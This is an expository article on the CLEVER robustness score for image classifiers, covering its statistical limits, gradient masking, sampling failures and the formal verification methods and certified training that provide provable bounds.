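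The fitting step uses maximum likelihood, choosing the a, b and c that make the observed maxima most probable. Weng and Zhang note in their code that the standard optimiser sometimes diverged to very large values or settled on a bad fit, so they added a small penalty on c² and ran the optimiser from seven starting values of c. Their program keeps the result with the highest p-value in a goodness-of-fit test. If that p-value is below 0.001, the program uses the largest sample instead.

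### How well the distribution fitted

The goodness-of-fit test is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted curve. A low p-value means that a gap this large would be unlikely if the data followed the curve. Weng and colleagues accepted a fit when the p-value was above 0.05. Across eleven networks, two norms and three kinds of target class, the share of fits that passed ranged from 93.3% to 100%, and was above 99% in most cases. The lowest share was for a digit network with bounded ReLU units, the same network whose score needed more batches.

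These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The standard test assumes that the curve was fixed in advance, but the released program fits each curve to 500 maxima and then tests it on the same 500, which makes the p-values too high. Choosing the best of seven fits by p-value raises them further. The test is also most sensitive to gaps in the middle of the distribution, while CLEVER uses only the endpoint, and two curves that agree closely over the range of the data can have quite different endpoints.

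### The 2018 results

Weng and colleagues computed scores for four networks trained on MNIST, four trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. For each of the two smaller datasets, the networks were:

- a network with one hidden layer;
- a seven-layer convolutional network, or CNN, which applies the same small filters all over the image;
- the same CNN with defensive distillation, a defence that retrains the network on the class probabilities it gave before;
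- the same CNN with bounded ReLU units, whose output cannot rise above a fixed ceiling.

The CLEVER experiments computed targeted scores for 500 test images from each of the smaller datasets and 100 from ImageNet, using three rival classes per image: a random class, the class the network ranked last, and the class it ranked second. They computed untargeted scores for 100 images per dataset. Both sets excluded misclassified images.

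"Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks: An Extreme Value Theory Approach" compares CLEVER scores with the sizes of the perturbations that two attacks, Carlini-Wagner and I-FGSM, found on the same images. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses gradient descent to look for a small perturbation that changes the label. I-FGSM takes repeated steps, each moving every pixel in the direction that best helps to change the label. Both attacks succeeded on every image, so the size of each perturbation they found is an upper bound on the minimal perturbation for that image. The table gives the average L2 results for untargeted attacks.

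| Network | Carlini-Wagner attack | CLEVER | CLEVER as a share of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 | 74% |
| MNIST, CNN | 1.500 | 0.721 | 48% |
| MNIST, CNN with distillation | 1.548 | 0.865 | 56% |
| MNIST, CNN with bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 | 62% |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 0.195 | 0.072 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN with distillation | 0.285 | 0.130 | 46% |
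| CIFAR-10, CNN with bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 | 28% |

Every average CLEVER score was below the average distortion found by the attacks, as it should be for an estimate of a lower bound, but for some individual images the score was higher. The gap was wider in L-infinity, where the better attack on the CIFAR-10 CNN averaged 0.018 and CLEVER averaged 0.002.

Weng and colleagues suggest that a large gap may mean a stronger attack exists. The gap may also arise because the Lipschitz theorem can give too short a distance even with an exact constant. The gap alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

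CLEVER fares better in a comparison with an older estimator. Wood and Zhang (1996) had also used extreme value theory to estimate a Lipschitz constant, for functions of one variable, but they sampled slopes between pairs of points. Weng and colleagues applied that method to the CIFAR-10 CNN with random target classes. It gave an average L2 distance of 2.497, compared with 0.146 for CLEVER and 0.372 for the perturbations the attack had found. The older method probably failed because a line between two random points in 3,072 dimensions runs almost at right angles to the gradient. Even for a linear function, the slope along such a line is typically about 1/55 of the steepest slope. CLEVER uses the gradient's length, which gives the steepest slope at each point, so it has to search over points but not directions.

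### Whether the scores rank networks correctly

A score that is too low for every network could still show which network is more robust. Weng and colleagues conclude that CLEVER's ranking of networks agrees well with the attacks' ranking. On CIFAR-10, the two rankings differ only in whether the distilled CNN or the network with one hidden layer comes first. Both place the distilled CNN above the plain CNN, and the plain CNN above its bounded ReLU version.

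On MNIST, CLEVER scores agree poorly with the results of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The plain CNN ranks second of four networks in robustness by the attack but last by CLEVER. Adding bounded ReLU units raises the average CLEVER score from 0.721 to 0.833, which Weng and colleagues interpret as a gain in robustness, but the L2 perturbations that the attack needs shrink from 1.500 to 1.337.

The ImageNet networks, for which CLEVER was meant to be most useful, show the same problem. These are the average L2 results for random target classes:

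| Network | Carlini-Wagner attack | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 |

CLEVER and the attacks rank the three networks in opposite orders. The attack results are close together and are only upper bounds, so they don't prove that CLEVER's order is wrong. But a developer choosing among these networks would choose a different one depending on the measure, and could not tell from the scores which measure to follow.

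### The second-order score

The original score depends on the steepest slope anywhere in the ball, even if the slope at the input is gentle. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposes a second-order version that starts from the slope at the input and uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the margin, to estimate how quickly the slope can grow. ReLU networks, including the toy network, have kinks where the Hessian does not exist, so the method applies only to networks with smooth units such as tanh.

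Let b be the length of the gradient at x, and let a now stand for the largest norm of the Hessian anywhere in the ball. In L2, a second-order version of the mean value theorem gives

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − b‖δ‖ − ½a‖δ‖².

The right-hand side stays non-negative up to the distance

min( (−b + √(b² + 2a·g(x))) / a, R ).

For example, if the margin is 2, the slope at the input is 1, the Hessian norm is at most 2, and R = 1, then the second-order bound is (−1 + √9)/2 = 1. These values allow the slope to reach 3 at the edge of the ball, so the first-order bound is only 2/3. The first-order bound can be larger when the gradient changes quickly but stays small.

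Backpropagation gives b exactly, but a is again the maximum of a function over a ball. Weng and colleagues estimate it as before, with random points, batch maxima and a reverse Weibull fit. At each point they run power iteration to find the norm of the Hessian. The released sampling code instead computes the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue, because only downward curvature can make the margin fall faster. The resulting value of a is smaller than the theorem requires, but the inequality still holds. However, stopping power iteration early makes a too small and the score too high, in addition to any sampling error.

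Weng and colleagues compared the first-order and second-order versions on a seven-layer tanh network with 72.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, using 100 batches of 200 samples for each. With the least likely class as the target, the average L2 score was 0.057 for the first-order version and 0.051 for the second-order version. With a random target, the scores were 0.049 and 0.036. The average L2 distortion found by the Carlini-Wagner attack was 0.310 for the least likely target and 0.264 for a random target, so both versions' scores were less than a fifth of the attack's distortion.

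The second-order score was higher than the first-order score for 24% of images with a random target and for 82% with the runner-up class as the target, where it was 58% higher on average. Weng and colleagues treat a higher score as an improvement. This would be correct if both scores were certificates, because the larger of two valid lower bounds is also valid and is tighter. But the scores are estimates, so the higher one may just have the larger error, and taking the higher of the two for each image would favour overestimates.

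### Later uses

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of 18 Deep Image Classification Models*, used CLEVER as one of several measures, alongside attacks, to compare 18 ImageNet classifiers. The study shows that CLEVER can be run on many large networks, but it is not an independent test of the method, because five of the study's six authors had also worked on the original CLEVER paper.

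The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library that began at IBM, also includes functions for computing the targeted and untargeted scores. Users choose the radius, the number of batches and the batch size. Each of these can change the result, so CLEVER scores from different sources are comparable only if the settings match.

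## When CLEVER overstates the safe distance

If CLEVER underestimates the steepest slope near the input, the score is longer than the distance that the Lipschitz theorem certifies. It may still be shorter than the true distance to a label change, because the theorem usually certifies less than that. Suppose the margin is 2, the steepest slope is 4 and the nearest label change is 1 away, so the theorem certifies 0.5. An estimated slope of 3 gives a score of 0.67, which happens to be safe, though no proof supports it. An estimated slope of 1.5 gives a score of 1.33, which is farther than the nearest label change.

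### Scores that attacks refute

If an attack succeeds with a perturbation smaller than the CLEVER score for the same image and target class, the score is not a lower bound. Weng and colleagues counted these cases on 100 photographs for each of their three ImageNet networks. The table gives the share of images on which the L2 score exceeded the perturbation from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Network | Least likely class | Random class | Runner-up class |
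|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 25% | 23% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| MobileNet | 4% | 2% | 0% |

Weng and colleagues concluded that CLEVER is accurate for most images, and that the Inception-v3 scores that were too high exceeded the attack's result only slightly. But these percentages are minimum error rates, because a score below the attack's perturbation can still be above the true minimum. For all three networks, no score exceeded the perturbation found by the weaker I-FGSM attack, whose L2 perturbations were several times longer. No score exceeded the attacks' perturbations in L-infinity either, but much larger errors could go undetected there, because the scores averaged 0.001 to 0.003 while the perturbations averaged 0.006 to 0.031.

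For the smaller datasets, the CLEVER paper reports only averages. Unlike the untargeted averages, five of the targeted L2 averages were above the attack results:

| Network | Target class | Carlini-Wagner attack | CLEVER | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN with bounded ReLU | Least likely | 2.349 | 3.312 | 41% |
| MNIST, CNN with bounded ReLU | Random | 1.923 | 2.565 | 33% |
| MNIST, CNN with bounded ReLU | Runner-up | 1.404 | 1.583 | 13% |
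| MNIST, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 1.128 | 1.383 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 | 129% |

In each row, at least one image must have a score larger than a perturbation that changed its label. It is also odd that the CIFAR-10 network's scores hardly depend on the target class. They average 0.620 for the least likely class and 0.599 for the runner-up, although the runner-up has the smallest margin and the attack's perturbation falls from 1.123 for the least likely class to 0.262 for the runner-up.

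The bounded ReLU network may have scored too high because its units are flat both below zero and above their ceiling. Random points far from the image could push many units into these flat regions, where they contribute nothing to the gradient. The sampled gradients would then be smaller than those an attack encounters close to the image. Weng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Goodfellow's staircase

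Goodfellow showed that the error can be much larger than this. His argument concerns gradient masking, a property of a model that makes its gradients uninformative although label-changing perturbations still exist. Take any fragile classifier g and round its input before g receives it, so that the whole model is f(x) = g(h(x)) with

h(x) = ceil(c·x)/c,

where ceil rounds up to the next whole number. With c = 255, this rounds each input value to one of the 255 steps in each unit interval, about the precision of an ordinary digital image. The model is almost as easy to fool as before. But h is a staircase, flat everywhere except at the jumps, and a random point has zero probability of landing exactly on a jump. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, and CLEVER treats the model as constant.

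CLEVER applies only to functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps lacks. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp that takes up a fraction δ of the step. The new function has a finite Lipschitz constant, so the theorem applies. Its slope on the ramps is 1/δ, so narrower ramps increase the true constant. They also make it less likely that any sample lands on a ramp.

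Suppose such a staircase, with 255 steps per unit and δ = 10^−7, comes before the toy network. At (0,0) the margin is still 2, and the distance to the nearest label change is still within 1/255 of its old value of 1. Each sample has two coordinates, so its chance of landing on a ramp is at most 2 × 10^−7, and the chance that any of the 512,000 samples has a nonzero gradient is at most about 10%. In the remaining runs, at least about 90%, the estimated slope is zero and the score is the cap, 5. If a sample lands on a ramp, its gradient length is at least 10^7, and dividing the margin by the largest sampled gradient length gives a score of at most 2 × 10^−7. No run gives a score close to the true distance of about 1. The exact Lipschitz constant is 2 × 10^7, so the theorem certifies a distance of 10^−7, which is correct but too small to be useful.

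Goodfellow also argued that the theorem's conditions never hold on a real computer. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the output of any function that isn't constant changes in small jumps. This can matter in practice when a network contains sigmoid units, whose output levels off towards 0 or 1. Far along the flat part, the computer rounds the tiny slope to zero, so the gradient no longer reflects any sensitivity that passes through the unit, much as with the staircase.

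A user cannot tell from a high CLEVER score whether the network is robust or its gradients have vanished.

### The reply from CLEVER's developers

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng and colleagues replied that they intend the score for white-box use, by people who know how the network processes its input and can allow for a rounding layer. They also pointed out that backpropagation computes slopes from each layer's formula, without comparing the outputs at two nearby inputs, so ordinary rounding of the outputs does not make the gradient zero. This is a good answer to the claim that limited precision alone defeats the method.

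Their answer on saturation is weaker. CLEVER uses the class scores before the softmax, the last step in many classifiers, which turns scores into probabilities and becomes very flat when one class is far ahead. This avoids saturation in the softmax, but Goodfellow's example used sigmoid units inside the network, which can saturate before the network produces any class scores.

For the staircase, Weng and colleagues used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which other researchers had developed to attack masked networks. The program applies h when computing the network's output, but during backpropagation it treats h as if it returned its input unchanged. The sampled gradient is then the gradient of g at the rounded point h(x). For the toy network with 255 steps, this restores the estimated slope of 2 and a score of 1, which is almost exactly right.

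They tested the technique on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet network, with two transformations that mask gradients. One reduced each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression at quality 75. They used 100 images and 200 batches of 1,024 samples. These are the average L2 scores:

| Input transformation | Runner-up class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
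| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Reduction to 3 bits | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

The scores fell by 19 to 28%. Weng and colleagues took the lack of any increase as evidence that the transformations add no real robustness, and concluded that their results remedy Goodfellow's concerns.

The experiment shows that masking of a known kind need not inflate the score, but not that the new scores are safe. With the stand-in, the program measures the slope of g and ignores the slope of the transformation, even though the transformation can make a model more fragile. Suppose a layer before the toy network rounds each input up to a multiple of 1.1. It leaves (0,0) unchanged but turns (0.01, 0) into (1.1, 0), where the margin is −0.2 and the label is B. The same happens for any positive x1, however small, so the true safe distance is zero, yet the stand-in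 still gives an estimated slope of 2 and a score of 1.

Weng and colleagues justify the stand-in by noting that h(x) is usually close to x, but in this example it isn't. Their 3-bit reduction also has steps 32 brightness levels wide, so changing a pixel by one level can change the network's input by 32. The paper gives one average attack result for each target class and none for the separate transformations, so readers cannot check whether each transformed network's score was below the size of the perturbations that fool it.

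### Masking that nobody has recognised

Some networks mask their gradients without having a masking layer that a developer could notice and replace. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on images altered by a single-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels. The network then classified 88.5% of test images correctly under a single-step attack of that size, but only 71% of unaltered images and none under a multi-step attack of the same size. It had learned to defeat the attack used in training, and no component of its design caused the masking. Gomes also found signs of masking in two of eleven published defences, and warns that people may be unable to tell whether a network masks its gradients, because the attack that would reveal it may still be unknown.

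But these networks would not necessarily make CLEVER overstate the safe distance. In the masked networks that Gomes plotted, the training loss rises sharply close to the image and then falls again, so the gradient there is long but points in an unhelpful direction. CLEVER uses only the gradient's length, so a long gradient lowers the score whichever way it points. Weng and colleagues also argue that random samples are likely to fall outside a small masked region around the image. CLEVER can overstate the safe distance when masking makes gradients short throughout the sampled region. Gomes did not compute CLEVER scores, so his results do not show how often this happens in trained networks.

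Attacks are also a poor check on CLEVER when gradients vanish. Most strong attacks follow gradients, so they may fail on the same images that receive high CLEVER scores. The failed attacks would then seem to confirm the scores, even though vanishing gradients caused both results.

### What random samples miss

Sampling can also miss steep slopes in a network without gradient masking. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, the part of the ball within 0.9R of the centre holds only 0.9^3072 of the volume, or about 3 × 10^−141, so in practice no uniform sample will fall there.

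Yet labels change much closer to the image than that. In the 2018 experiments, R was 5, but the Carlini-Wagner attack changed the CIFAR-10 CNN's label with perturbations averaging 0.195. Uniform samples would therefore lie in a thin shell about 25 times as far from the image as these label changes. If the steepest slopes are near the image, the samples miss them. The released program spreads its sample distances more evenly, so roughly one sample in fifteen falls within 0.195 of the image.

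Spreading the distances does not solve the problem of direction. A random point at a distance of 5 has typically moved only 5/√3072, or about 0.09, along the direction that an attack would take. Consider a margin

g(x) = 2 − 0.1s − 10·relu(s − 0.5),

where s is how far x has moved from the image along one fixed direction. The gradient has length 0.1 until s reaches 0.5, and length 10.1 after that. An attack that follows the gradient moves straight along this direction and reaches the boundary at s = 0.69. But only about one random point in 70 million has s above 0.5, so 512,000 samples have less than a 1% chance of including one.

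In the other 99% of runs, every sampled gradient has length 0.1. The margin divided by 0.1 is 20, and the cap reduces the score to 5, seven times the true distance. This function has no rounding or saturated units, and its gradient at the image points directly at the nearest label change, so the simplest gradient attack would find that change.

Taking more samples helps very little in high dimensions. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyses a method that estimates a Lipschitz constant from slopes between pairs of random points. In the worst case, where the function reaches its steepest slope at a single point, the probability that n samples give too low an estimate is at most 3·exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)), where δ is the tolerance for error, d is the number of inputs and κ is a constant that depends on d. Halving δ multiplies the number of samples needed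 for the same assurance by 2^(2d−1), which is 8 for two inputs and about 10^1849 for a CIFAR-10 image. CLEVER samples gradients, so it needs only one well-placed point rather than two, but the chance of landing within a small distance of a given point still shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs.

A certificate needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that anyone who has not sampled every point can construct only a lower confidence bound, a number that the constant exceeds with some stated probability.

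### A good fit with the wrong end-point

The reverse Weibull fit is meant to make up for missing samples, but a curve that passes the goodness-of-fit test can still have the wrong end-point. In the earlier example, the batch maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution with a = 10, b = 5 and c = 10, and the correct bound for a margin of 5 is 0.5. Two other curves from the same family are almost the same as the true one over the range of the data:

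| End-point a | b | c | Largest gap from the true curve | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.027 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 10 | 20 | 0.013 | 0.33 |

With 500 maxima, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level rejects a curve only if it differs from the data by more than about 0.06 at some point, so all three curves would usually pass. The largest of the 500 maxima is typically about 7.4, so the data also do not rule out an end-point of 7.5, which would make the score a third too high.

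The three curves are so similar because they share the same values of a − b (5) and b/c (0.5), which largely determine where the maxima are centred and how widely they spread. Moving the end-point while holding these values fixed mostly changes the tail of the curve, where there is little or no data.

Even a perfect fit describes only the kind of gradients in the sample. In the example with 3,072 inputs, a steep region contains one point in 70 million. If gradients in the rest of the ball varied in length, their maxima might follow a reverse Weibull distribution closely, and the test would give a high p-value. The fitted end-point would be the upper limit on gradient length in the rest of the ball, and the data would contain no sign of the steep region.

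### Comparisons with exact constants

Jordan and Dimakis also measured the errors of CLEVER and a simpler estimate, the largest gradient in a random sample, against the exact Lipschitz constants of their small digit and synthetic-data networks.

| | Digits | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the largest sampled gradient | −42% | −33% |
| Error of CLEVER's estimate | −37% | +28% |
| Resulting distance, relative to the exact certificate | 1.59 times | 0.78 times |

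On the digits, the largest sampled gradient was 42% too short, and extreme value theory made up about an eighth of the shortfall. The resulting safe distance would be 59% longer than the theorem allows. On the synthetic data, the fit overestimated the largest gradient, so the distance would be too short, which is safe. A developer therefore cannot correct CLEVER scores by multiplying by a fixed factor. Jordan and Dimakis also found that the estimates they tracked became less accurate as training went on, so an error measured on one network may not apply to the same network a few epochs later.

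*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports results more favorable to CLEVER. It introduces a program, lipDT, that divides the input region into boxes and computes an interval that must contain the gradient in each box. The program discards boxes that cannot contain the steepest slope, splits the others and repeats. It rounds every interval outwards, so rounding errors cannot make the computed slope too small.

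The first experiment used a random ReLU network with two inputs and two hidden units, in a region of radius 10^−7 around a point where two kinks cross. The exact Lipschitz constant was 0.323. CLEVER estimated 0.282, which is 13% too low and would make its score 15% too high. Three programs based on methods with proofs, including the one by Jordan and Dimakis, all returned 0.041, which is 87% too low. Rounding errors had caused them to miss the steeper slopes, and a certified distance based on their answer would have been almost eight times the correct one. With larger regions, these programs and CLEVER all reached the correct value. Methods with proofs thus avoid sampling error, but the software that applies them may still need safeguards against rounding.

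In the second experiment, which used a digit network with 784 inputs and 20 hidden units, CLEVER's estimate was within 0.00003% of the exact constant. The region had a radius of only 0.001, and lipDT found the exact value without splitting the region. This suggests that the gradient barely varied there, in which case a single sample would have been enough. The result is therefore little evidence of CLEVER's accuracy in a ball of radius 5, where the gradient can vary widely.

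Jordan and Dimakis hope that developers of unproven methods will test them against exact answers on small networks and extrapolate to larger ones. On networks with at most 70 hidden units, the results for CLEVER so far range from 37% too low to 28% too high, with some almost exact. These results offer little basis for predicting CLEVER's error on a network such as ResNet-50.

### Whether the rankings survive

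These errors differ in size from network to network, so they can distort comparisons. If one network's slope estimate were 37% too low and another's 28% too high, as in the averages that Jordan and Dimakis report, two networks with the same certified distance would receive scores that differ by a factor of two. That is more than the difference among the ImageNet networks in the 2018 experiments, where the highest average score for random targets was 1.6 times the lowest.

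The bounded ReLU network for MNIST shows how wrong a CLEVER ranking can be. With the least likely class as the target, CLEVER ranked it first of the four MNIST networks, but the attack needed a smaller perturbation for it than for any of the others. Its average score was 2.6 times that of the plain CNN, although the attack needed a slightly smaller perturbation for it than for the CNN. Attack results alone do not usually establish a ranking, but here they prove that the network's average score was at least 41% higher than its true average safe distance.

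## Proving a bound by tracking every possible output

CLEVER can overstate the safe distance because its random samples may miss the part of the ball where the margin falls fastest. A verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a network, computes a lower limit on the margin without sampling. This limit holds for every input within a given radius. If it is above zero, no perturbation within that radius changes the label.

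The computed limit may be lower than any margin the network produces, so the proof can fail even though the network is robust. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if everything it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes has to answer "unknown", though more computation reduces the number of unknowns.

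### Carrying a range through each layer

Interval propagation gives every value in the network a lower and an upper limit. It starts with the inputs, each of which can change by at most ε (an L-infinity ball), and works forward one layer at a time. For the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. For the lower limit, it does the opposite. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so interval propagation applies it directly to both limits.

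For the toy network at (0,0), the calculation is short:

- Both inputs lie between −ε and ε.
- The sums x1+x2 and x1−x2 both lie between −2ε and 2ε.
- After ReLU, both values lie between 0 and 2ε.
- The margin is 2 minus both values, so it lies between 2 − 4ε and 2.

The lower limit is positive for every ε below 0.5, which certifies a distance of 0.5, half the true one. The bound is loose because the two sums share their inputs and cannot reach 2ε at the same time, but interval propagation treats them as if they could. The product of layer norms gave the same answer for the same reason. Interval propagation takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

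### Enclosing each ReLU between straight lines

Linear relaxation keeps track of shared inputs by bounding each unit with a formula instead of two numbers. Two widely used versions are CROWN (2018), which Weng and Zhang helped develop, and DeepPoly (2019).

Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and relu(z) equals z. If u is at most 0, the unit is always off and relu(z) is 0. Only a unit with l below zero and u above it is uncertain. On that range the graph of relu bends at zero, and the straight line between its two ends never passes below it:

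relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 bounds the ReLU from below. The program replaces each uncertain ReLU with an upper line if the unit's output reduces the margin, and with a lower line if it raises the margin. The result is a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the margin, and Hölder's inequality gives its exact minimum over the ball.

In the toy network, l is −2ε and u is 2ε, so the upper line is z/2 + ε. Both units reduce the margin, which gives

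g(x) ≥ 2 − ((x1+x2)/2 + ε) − ((x1−x2)/2 + ε) = 2 − 2ε − x1.

The two x2 terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. Since x1 is at most ε, the margin is at least 2 − 3ε, and the certified distance is 2/3.

The same calculation in L2 certifies 0.83, whereas the product of layer norms gave the exact answer of 1. Linear relaxation is therefore not always better than a Lipschitz certificate. A user can compute both and keep the larger bound.

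In a deeper network, the program also needs l and u for the units in later layers. It finds them by treating each unit as the network's output and repeating the procedure. Any slope α between 0 and 1 for each lower line gives a valid bound. CROWN and DeepPoly set α by a fixed rule, while a later version called α-CROWN improves it by gradient ascent. Stopping the ascent early gives a looser bound, but still a valid one. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) cites earlier work suggesting that methods of this kind, which relax one layer at a time, share a limit on how tight their bounds can be.

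### Splitting until the question is settled

Complete methods remove the remaining error by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Take the toy network with ε = 0.9. Linear relaxation gives a lower limit of 2 − 2.7 = −0.7, which settles nothing. A branch-and-bound verifier then chooses an uncertain unit and splits on it:

- If the first unit is off, it contributes nothing. Relaxing only the second gives a margin of at least 2 − 2ε = 0.2, so this case is safe.
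- If the first unit is on, it contributes exactly x1+x2. Relaxing the second still gives −0.7, so the verifier splits again.
- If both units are on, the margin is 2 − 2·x1, which is at least 0.2.
- If the first is on and the second is off, the margin is 2 − x1 − x2, again at least 0.2.

The verifier has proved the label safe at a distance of 0.9 using three final cases instead of all four combinations. The lower limit in each case is 2 − 2ε, so the same argument works for any ε below 1, and splitting finds the true distance of 1. With ε = 1.1, the case with both units on has a lower limit of −0.2, reached at (1.1, 0). That point belongs to class B, so the verifier returns it as a counterexample.

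Once every unit is fixed on or off, the network is linear and the remaining problem is easy, so the search must eventually end. The main challenge is settling cases early. β-CROWN includes the conditions from earlier splits when it computes the bound, and it runs on graphics processors, which can handle many cases in parallel. For networks with few inputs, some verifiers split the input region instead of the units.

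A mixed-integer program, which Jordan and Dimakis used to find the steepest slope, can also minimise the margin directly. For each uncertain unit with input z and output y, it adds a switch a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With a = 1, these inequalities force y to equal z, and with a = 0 they force y to be 0. If the solver lets a take any value between 0 and 1, the highest y the inequalities allow is exactly the upper line of the linear relaxation. Integer programming therefore starts from much the same bound as CROWN and tightens it by fixing switches at 0 or 1.

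Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers use logic to determine whether the ball contains an input with a negative margin. The solver guesses which units are on and checks whether the resulting linear inequalities can all hold. If they can't, it records the combination of guesses responsible and never tries that combination again. NeuralSAT, a current verifier, combines this kind of learning with linear bounds on each layer.

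### From a yes-or-no answer to a distance

A verifier checks one radius at a time. Binary search over the radius gives the exact distance if the verifier is complete and a certified distance if it is incomplete.

Suppose a user applies the linear relaxation to the toy network and searches between 0 and 1. The verifier succeeds at 0.5, fails at 0.75, succeeds at 0.625 and fails at 0.6875, so after four runs the certified lower bound is 0.625. Each further run halves the gap between the last success and the last failure, and the bound approaches 2/3.

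If the verifier is incomplete, its failure at 0.75 shows only that the method is too weak at that radius, since the label is safe up to 1. Unless it reaches its time limit, a complete verifier that can't prove a radius safe returns a counterexample, so the search closes in on the true distance from both sides.

### Why exact verification can take so long

Each split can double the number of cases, and no known algorithm always avoids this growth. Deciding whether some input in a ball violates the property is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a result that Szász and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues. Checking a proposed counterexample only requires running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", holds.

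Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that encodes 3-SAT problems as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A simplified encoding shows how this works. Let each variable be an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause above, the network computes

relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. For each variable the network also computes relu(a) − relu(2a − 1), which is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere between. The sum of all these terms is never negative, and it reaches zero only at a choice of true and false values that satisfies every clause.

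Suppose that sum is the margin and the starting input has every coordinate at 0.5. The L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around this input contains every possible choice of values, so the margin can reach zero in the ball exactly when all the clauses can hold together. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and no one has found a way to do that despite decades of trying.

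This is a statement about the worst case. The competition's benchmark contained 100 such problems with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all of them within time limits averaging about 100 seconds per problem.

When a verifier runs out of time, it has shown neither that the label is safe nor that it can change. Researchers count such an image as uncertified, so certified accuracy remains a valid lower bound, but a faster computer or a longer time limit can raise it for the same network.

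### Training networks that are easier to verify

A unit that is always on or always off within the ball needs neither a relaxation nor a split. The number of uncertain units depends partly on how the network is written. For instance, a unit whose input z always lies between 1 and 3 outputs z. Replacing it with relu(z − 2) − relu(2 − z) + 2 gives the same output but creates two uncertain units. A program called Relusplitter uses this idea to make test problems by turning a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify.

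Certified training makes the network itself easier to verify. During training, the program computes a lower limit on the margin over a chosen radius around each image, usually by interval propagation, and adjusts the weights to raise that limit. This narrows the ranges inside the network, so fewer units are uncertain and even a crude proof can succeed. But the limits underestimate the margin, especially early in training, and a network trained on them alone loses more accuracy than necessary. MTL-IBP therefore trains on a weighted mix of the interval limit and the result of an ordinary attack.

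Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP for VNN-COMP 2026 and describes their results as state of the art. He ran a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and all the radii are measured in the L-infinity norm.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
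|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven-layer CNN | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wider version | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven-layer CNN | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wider version | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Seven-layer CNN | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wider version | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

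At a radius of 2/255, every value in the image may change by up to two brightness levels. Certified accuracy at this radius has improved a good deal since 2020, when Jia and Rinard trained a small CIFAR-10 network that reached 44.73%. But at eight levels, the best network is both correct and certified on little more than a third of the images.

Accuracy falls as the training radius grows. The seven-layer CNN loses 26 percentage points of ordinary accuracy when the radius rises from 2/255 to 8/255. The total loss is larger because training at 2/255 already lowers accuracy, but the competition report includes no ordinarily trained network for comparison.

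The timeouts also leave unclear which of the two networks is more robust at a radius of 2/255. The wider network has the lower certified accuracy, but if every image that timed out were robust, the true share of images that are both correctly classified and robust would be 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the other.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

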